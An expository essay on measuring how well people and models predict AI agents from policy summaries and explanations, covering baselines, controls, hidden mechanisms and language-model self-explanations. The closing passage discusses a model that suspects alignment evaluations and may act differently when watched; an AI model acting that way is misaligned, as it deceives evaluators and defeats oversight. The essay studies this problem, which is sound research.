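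Reconstruction accuracy excludes the states shown in the summary but can include near copies of them. Suppose a test has 300 states, of which 200 closely resemble one in the summary. An observer who gets 95% of those right and 35% of the rest scores 75%, which is a poor measure of how well they generalise. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases can be large. Zhang and colleagues' most accurate program had an average error of 0.54 cm on new flights through familiar scenes and 9.34 cm in unfamiliar ones, 17 times as much. A study of summaries could report accuracy separately for states close to and far from the nearest example.

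### What an observer could score without a summary

Suppose a car carries on in 80 of 100 test states and brakes in the other 20. Three observers make these predictions:

| Observer | Right when the car carries on | Right when it brakes | Accuracy | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "carries on" | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 50% |
| Says "brakes" at random, 20% of the time | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68% | 50% |
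| Expects braking too often | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 88% |

The observer who always says "carries on" cannot tell when the car will brake, but has the same accuracy as the one who predicts every case of braking. Giving each action equal weight, as in the last column, gives them different scores. So does testing with equal numbers of each action, as Lage and colleagues did in their test with people.

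Comparing a score with random guessing can also mislead. If an agent takes one of two actions 80% of the time, always answering with that action scores 80%, while random guessing scores 50%. A score of 75% is therefore better than random guessing but worse than a fixed answer. In the six-cell grid, the best two-cell summary for the imitation observer led to an accuracy of two thirds on the three unseen cells, and answering "left" for all three would score the same. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list being easy to guess among the drawbacks of tests where participants predict an agent's next action.

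*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tests explanations that language models give of their own answers, uses a formula that adjusts for the starting point:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If we use the fixed answer's 80% as the baseline instead of the accuracy without an explanation, an observer who scores 85% has achieved a quarter of the possible improvement, and one who scores 75% has a gain of minus a quarter. But the formula becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 100%. A rise from 95% to 96% counts as a gain of 20%, and could come from one more correct answer in a hundred.

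People also bring prior knowledge to the test. A driver can predict that a competent car will stop at a red light without having seen it do so. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tried to remove this advantage in a study of two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for incomes. They chose cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them and someone who always gave the true answer would score 50%. Even so, people averaged 63% on reviews and 71% on incomes before seeing any explanations.

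Simulated observers have the same problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a classifier's answers from a task description and the names of the possible answers. With no examples or explanations, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets where giving the true answer each time would score 50%. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the cases in which the classifier errs. For an agent, these would be states where it does something a sensible person wouldn't expect. Testing on such states is a good measure of what the summary taught but a poor estimate of accuracy in everyday use, so a study would ideally report scores for both unexpected and everyday behaviour.

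People may score well on a particular goal partly because they choose it often. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 100 people could identify which of four goals an agent was pursuing in Ms. Pac-Man. Given a sentence describing the agent's next action, they recognised the goal "survive" 46.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers across all four goals. Someone who picked it that often at random would be right in 36% of the cases where it was the goal, so this preference could account for about half of the apparent gain over guessing.

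### Short tests and confidence ratings

Towers and colleagues asked each person four questions about each type of explanation. Someone guessing at random has a 68% chance of getting at least one right. For the two weakest explanations, 72 and 67 people out of 100 managed this, about what we would expect if nobody had learned anything.

Lage and colleagues used nine questions, which is still too few to judge one person. With four possible treatments, about one in six people guessing at random would get at least four right (44%), close to the average of the better HIV group. Averaging over many people removes most of this luck, but it doesn't make the nine states more representative. If the difficulty of states varies with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an average over nine of them has a standard error of about 8 points, however many people take the test. Comparing two groups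 on the same states removes part of this error, but some can remain because a summary may help with some states more than others.

Hase and Bansal accounted for chance variation in both people and questions by repeatedly resampling both from their data and recalculating the result. With roughly 180 to 320 answers for each method and type of data, they could estimate an explanation's effect only to within about 9 to 13 points. Only one of the ten effects, a gain of 11 points, was clearly different from zero. Many studies of policy summaries are no larger, so their confidence intervals might be similarly wide if they included error from the choice of test states.

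Another difficulty is that confidence-weighted scores, like those in the driving study by Huang and colleagues, discourage honest ratings. Someone who is right with probability p and gives a confidence rating of c, from 1 to 7, scores c(2p − 1) on average. They therefore do best by answering 7 whenever p is above one half and 1 whenever it is below, even if their honest rating is in between.

The score can also rank a less accurate person above a more accurate one. Someone who gets four of six right and always rates their confidence at 2 averages 0.7. Someone who gets three right with a confidence of 7 and three wrong with a confidence of 1 averages 3. It may be reasonable to prefer the second person, who knows when to trust their own predictions, but the combined score doesn't show whether it came from accuracy or well-placed confidence. In the study by Towers and colleagues, more confident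 answers were more often right with one type of explanation and more often wrong with another. Reporting accuracy, confidence and the relationship between them separately avoids this confusion.

### Separating the summary from everything else

A person's score reflects the chosen examples, the way the screen presents them, what the person already knew and how hard they tried. A single group can't separate these. Suppose four possible actions are equally common in a test, and three groups of people get these results:

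| Group | Correct | Likely reason for the rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing (calculated) | 25% | |
| No summary | 40% | prior knowledge and the instructions |
| Random summary | 52% | seeing any examples at all |
| Chosen summary | 58% | the choice of examples |

The algorithm that chose the examples accounts for only 6 of the 33 points. The last figure alone would show only that people did more than twice as well as chance. Lage and colleagues included random summaries in their simulations, but their study with people had neither random summaries nor a group without a summary.

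The random summary must match the chosen one in length and layout. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, gives its simulated observers the same amount of text for each type of explanation. For a policy summary, the natural measure of length is the number of states, but Hase and Bansal point out that researchers could match viewing time instead, and the two may give different answers. A random summary may also be unusually good or bad. Huang and colleagues guarded against this by using the sequence with median informativeness out of 1,000. Another solution would be to show each person a different random summary.

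Researchers can measure the effect of the display by showing the same states in two layouts. Scores can also depend on whether the summary stays on screen. Unlike Lage and colleagues, Hase and Bansal hid the examples during the test. Some participants found the examples hard to remember, so the scores in that study partly measure memory.

Testing the same people before and after they see the material controls for prior knowledge with fewer resources. Hase and Bansal did this, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same design with both people and language models. But people may improve through practice alone, so it is still useful to include a group that takes both tests without seeing a summary.

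Effort is the hardest factor to measure. The time people take is a poor proxy for it, as Towers and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.33) between time and accuracy. Attention checks help but can introduce bias. If a confusing display makes more people fail the check, the people left in that group will be more capable than average, and the display will look better than it is.

### What a study should report

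Readers can interpret an accuracy figure if the study also gives:

- how the researchers chose and weighted the test states, and how closely these resemble the examples in the summary
- how they scored ties and skipped questions
- accuracy for each action, and the score for always giving the most common one
- results without a summary, and with random summaries of the same length and layout
- the number of people, test states and different summaries, with a margin of error that allows for all three
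- the cost of the wrong predictions, including the starting states and length of run used to calculate it
- confidence ratings, separately from accuracy
- how many people the researchers excluded from each group, and why

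## Whether correct prediction shows understanding of the agent

Many researchers treat the ability to predict a system's output, usually called *simulatability*, as the test of whether someone understands the system. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two versions of this test. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the system's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and works out what would need to change for the system to produce a different one. Reconstruction accuracy is a forward simulation score, with the policy summary as the explanation.

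Prediction tests are practical because they work with any kind of model and a computer can mark them. Once a researcher has chosen the test states, each prediction is either right or wrong. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) describes a more laborious alternative, in which researchers recorded people thinking aloud about a model, transcribed the interviews and classed every statement as accurate or inaccurate.

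Being able to predict an agent is also much of what users need. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose stated rule is to refuse a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor rule, but if the model does follow it, users know when the model will refuse harmless requests and when it will answer harmful ones. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) describes how poor predictions can lead to errors when people see a model answer a few questions and infer which others it can handle. In one example, a model that is better than another on every question causes more errors in use, because people trust it with questions it gets wrong.

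Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, sets a stricter standard for simulatability. To understand a model fully, a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. No policy summary can meet this standard, because it shows only what the agent does. Someone who has seen a summary might predict every action in a test without knowing how the agent chooses them. Whether that matters depends on what the person will use the knowledge for.

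### The right policy from the wrong reward

In the six-cell grid, an agent with a grey penalty of 10 acts exactly like the usual agent, whose grey penalty is 4, because both penalties belong to the same behavioural equivalence class. An observer who believes the usual agent's penalty is 10 therefore has an accuracy of 100% and a value difference of zero, and no further example from this grid could correct the mistake.

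Now suppose the bottom middle cell becomes a wall and the grid gains a third row of white cells underneath. The detour from the top right cell then takes six steps in white cells instead of four. If both agents plan again for the new map, they no longer act alike:

| Grey penalty | Cost of direct route | Cost of detour, old map | Cost of detour, new map | Action at top right, old map | Action at top right, new map |
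|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | down | left |
| 10 | 11 | 4 | 6 | down | down |

The observer expects the detour, but the agent crosses the grey cell. The observer is still right about the other six cells, so accuracy falls only to 86%. But if the grey cell is a flower bed, the robot's owner has learned that the robot won't take six steps to avoid damaging it.

### When conditions change

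An observer who predicts by copying similar cases has no model of the agent's reward to reason from. Suppose a new wall between the bottom left and bottom middle cells of the original grid blocks the detour. An agent that plans would now go left from the top right cell, through the grey one. An observer who had memorised the old policy would expect the agent to go down, then left along the bottom row, and then to keep hitting the wall.

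That prediction would be correct for some agents. Many trained agents follow a fixed rule and don't plan. If such an agent's description of its surroundings doesn't include the new wall, the agent will keep walking into the wall until someone retrains it. The observer who reasons about rewards would then be wrong, because they expect the agent to be more flexible than it is. To know which prediction to trust, a person needs to know whether the agent can plan, and they can't learn that from examples on the old grid.

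Predicting a system's output correctly doesn't tell a user whether to act on it. Lipton describes a model that estimated the risk of death for patients with pneumonia and gave lower estimates for those who also had asthma. These patients had died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A nurse who had seen a few cases could easily predict the model's estimates for patients with asthma. But if the hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would get less treatment and their risk would rise. The nurse would still predict the model's estimates correctly, even though they would now be too low.

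### Hidden mechanisms and rare failures

Two agents can behave identically in every example in a summary for different reasons. For instance, two cars may stop at every red light shown, one because it detects the light and the other because it has learned to stop when the car in front does. Observers will predict both cars correctly until the second one reaches a red light with no car ahead of it.

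Many tests of explanations assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) discusses. The cars show why this assumption is unsafe when the test covers a limited set of cases.

A limited test can also miss failures altogether. If an agent fails in one state in a thousand, a random test of 100 states has a 90% chance of including no failures.

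Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are needed for safety when nobody can list all the situations in which a system might fail. A prediction test of simulatability can use only situations that someone has listed or sampled, so it gives the least information about the cases for which people most need an explanation.

### Harder prediction tests

Defenders of prediction can reply that these problems come from using easy tests. Asking people about the three-row map would reveal who had the wrong penalty for grey cells. A counterfactual question could do the same without a new map. For example, people could be asked how long the detour would have to be before the agent crossed the grey cell. The correct answer is more than five steps, but an observer who believed the penalty was 10 would say more than eleven.

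Saulières notes that explanations that identify what would have to change for the agent to act differently are under-represented in explainable reinforcement learning. There is some evidence from classifiers that examples can help people with counterfactual tests. Hase and Bansal analysed these tests separately and found a clear improvement from a method that explains a decision by showing a typical similar case.

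The altered cases have to be chosen carefully. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that changing one detail at a time doesn't test whether people know how several factors combine, while changing too much tests other knowledge. In an example it takes from earlier work, a model explains its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Someone then has to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. This depends on what weight the model would give a dollar bill, which the explanation didn't mention. Similarly, if a summary showed only white and grey cells, a wrong prediction about red cells in a new grid wouldn't show that the observer had misunderstood the summary.

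Harder tests answer much of the objection about rewards but help less with hidden mechanisms. A researcher has to suspect that the car ahead matters before testing what the second car does at the front of a queue.

### Judging whether an update helped

People often need to make decisions about an agent without predicting each of its actions. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether 280 people could tell if a change to an agent had improved it. The agent moved around a grid, collecting balls worth 4, 2 or −2 points and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, people watched it play and corrected actions they disagreed with. The program then proposed a new policy, whichever one in a ready-made set best matched the corrections so far. The researchers warned people that an update could make the agent worse.

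Three groups watched the old and new policies side by side before accepting or rejecting the update. One group saw the policies on the board they had just corrected, one on a random board, and one on a board where the policies' scores differed most. A fourth group saw no demonstration and received every update automatically.

Some updates lowered the agent's average score over 18 boards. People who had seen the corrected board made the right choice about these updates only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance, while people who had seen the board with the largest difference were right 72.7% of the time. But when an update improved play on the corrected board itself, people who had seen that board recognised the improvement 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the largest-difference group.

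These results suggest that someone might predict the new policy perfectly on the board they corrected and still accept an update that makes the agent worse elsewhere, so a high prediction score may not show that they understand the update's overall effect. People also didn't seem to notice what they were missing. The corrected-board group agreed more strongly that the demonstrations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent, and overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

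The method would be harder to use in practice because the program chose the most revealing board using the same point values that the researchers used to mark people's answers. A program that knows these values can calculate which policy is better without asking people. People usually correct an agent because nobody has written down exactly what they want, and without that information it is harder to find the board that shows the most important difference. The analysis also appears to treat each person's choices as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

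### Questions about teams of agents

When there are several agents, users may care more about who does what, and in which order, than about individual moves. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked 116 people about robots on a search and rescue mission. A typical question was which robots had to work together to remove an obstacle. People averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 2 with a chart of the robots' tasks, and 0.9 with an animation of the robots. Both showed the most likely course of the mission, but viewers of the animation had to pick out the relevant moments themselves. This limits demonstrations even when they contain all the necessary information.

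The robots in that study followed a joint policy, whereas in Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, each robot decides for itself and sees only nearby cells, so the order of tasks can vary. The summary is a diagram of the tasks, labelled with the robots that complete them. An arrow between two tasks means one comes before the other, and tasks with no path of arrows between them may happen in either order. For nine robots and seven tasks, the diagram had 8 nodes, compared with a total of 534 in separate flowcharts for each robot.

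In a 20-person study first released in November 2025, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate flowcharts. The difference was significant, but some questions asked whether one task must always come before another, and the new summaries included a list of rules about task order. The study therefore measured how easily people could find information in the summary more than how well they could generalise from it.

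A second study, with 21 people, tested explanations of particular decisions: when robots do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. For the "why not" questions, people saw a map where the robots had failed to do a task, read an explanation of the missing conditions, and then made a prediction about a second map. On all three types of question, people did significantly better with the new explanations than with those from an older method. The new explanations also separated conditions that must hold from conditions that may matter, which is useful when the order of events varies.

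Explanations of this kind could fill some of the gaps in a summary. A summary might show that the robots usually clear the obstacle second, and an explanation could add that they can't clear it until two of them are there. But Boggess and colleagues tested summaries and explanations in separate studies, so their results don't show whether people would do better with both.

### Explanations of language models

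Researchers have recently used prediction to test language models' explanations of their own answers. An observer sees a model's answer to one question, with or without the explanation, and predicts its answer to an altered version of the question.

Reading a model's explanations can improve people's predictions by only a small amount. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, or about 14 more correct answers out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people changed a correct prediction because of a convincing detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

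Explanations seem to help more when other language models make the predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as health, business and ethics. The models' explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models gave the wrong answer.

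One of these cases is much like the problem of the wrong reward. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Its first answer fit both a preference for inaction and a preference for saving women, so the researchers could distinguish them only by changing the question.

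An observer can also predict well without learning anything about the particular model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared ways to predict how often different models change their answers. The average rate for other models had a correlation of 0.37 with a model's actual rate, compared with only 0.20 for the model's own prediction, even after it had seen the exact test questions.

Poché and colleagues found another shortcut in tests of explanations for text classifiers. Researchers sometimes replace category names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", so that an observer can't simply solve the classification task. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that only revealed which name each label stood for. It led to better predictions than any other explanation of the same type, although it contained no information about how the classifier works.

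As with agents in a grid, the distance between the test and the examples matters. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) separates predicting a familiar kind of action in a new case from predicting a new kind of action, such as whether a model will accept a bet at given odds. More capable models behaved more consistently across settings, so predicting them required less information about each one. If this also holds for agents that carry out long tasks, observers who infer an agent's beliefs and goals may predict its actions better than those who copy similar cases.

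### Whether looking inside the model helps

If behaviour doesn't reveal the mechanism, an alternative is to examine the model's internal workings. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this improves predictions in *Would this change your answer?*. They built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to look for the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

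Karvonen and colleagues then gave another language model the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools that read the studied model's internal activity. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier studies of models deliberately trained to behave unusually. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. One tool's output explicitly described the feature as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

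So information about a model's internals doesn't necessarily help an observer understand its behaviour, at least with these tools. The experiments with edited prompts were more informative. For an agent in a simulator, the equivalent is to change one thing in a state, run the agent again and show both results. Adding this to a policy summary would be useful because viewers could see what affected the action instead of inferring it from unrelated examples.

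### Behaviour in tests and in ordinary use

*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a language model can respond differently each time it is given the same prompt. A single example may therefore show an unusual response. A summary for such a model should report how often different responses occur, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their 30 responses.

More samples won't help if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Suppose a model considers, in nearly every test case, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This wouldn't prove that it acted differently as a result. But observers would have almost no examples of its behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test, so they couldn't tell whether it behaves well in general or only when it suspects one.

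The same would be true in the grid if the owner watched every demonstration. An observer could reconstruct the policy perfectly and predict every action in a test, as long as the owner watched the test too. To find out whether being watched changes the agent's behaviour, a designer would need examples from ordinary use, or pairs of cases that differ only in whether they look like a test.
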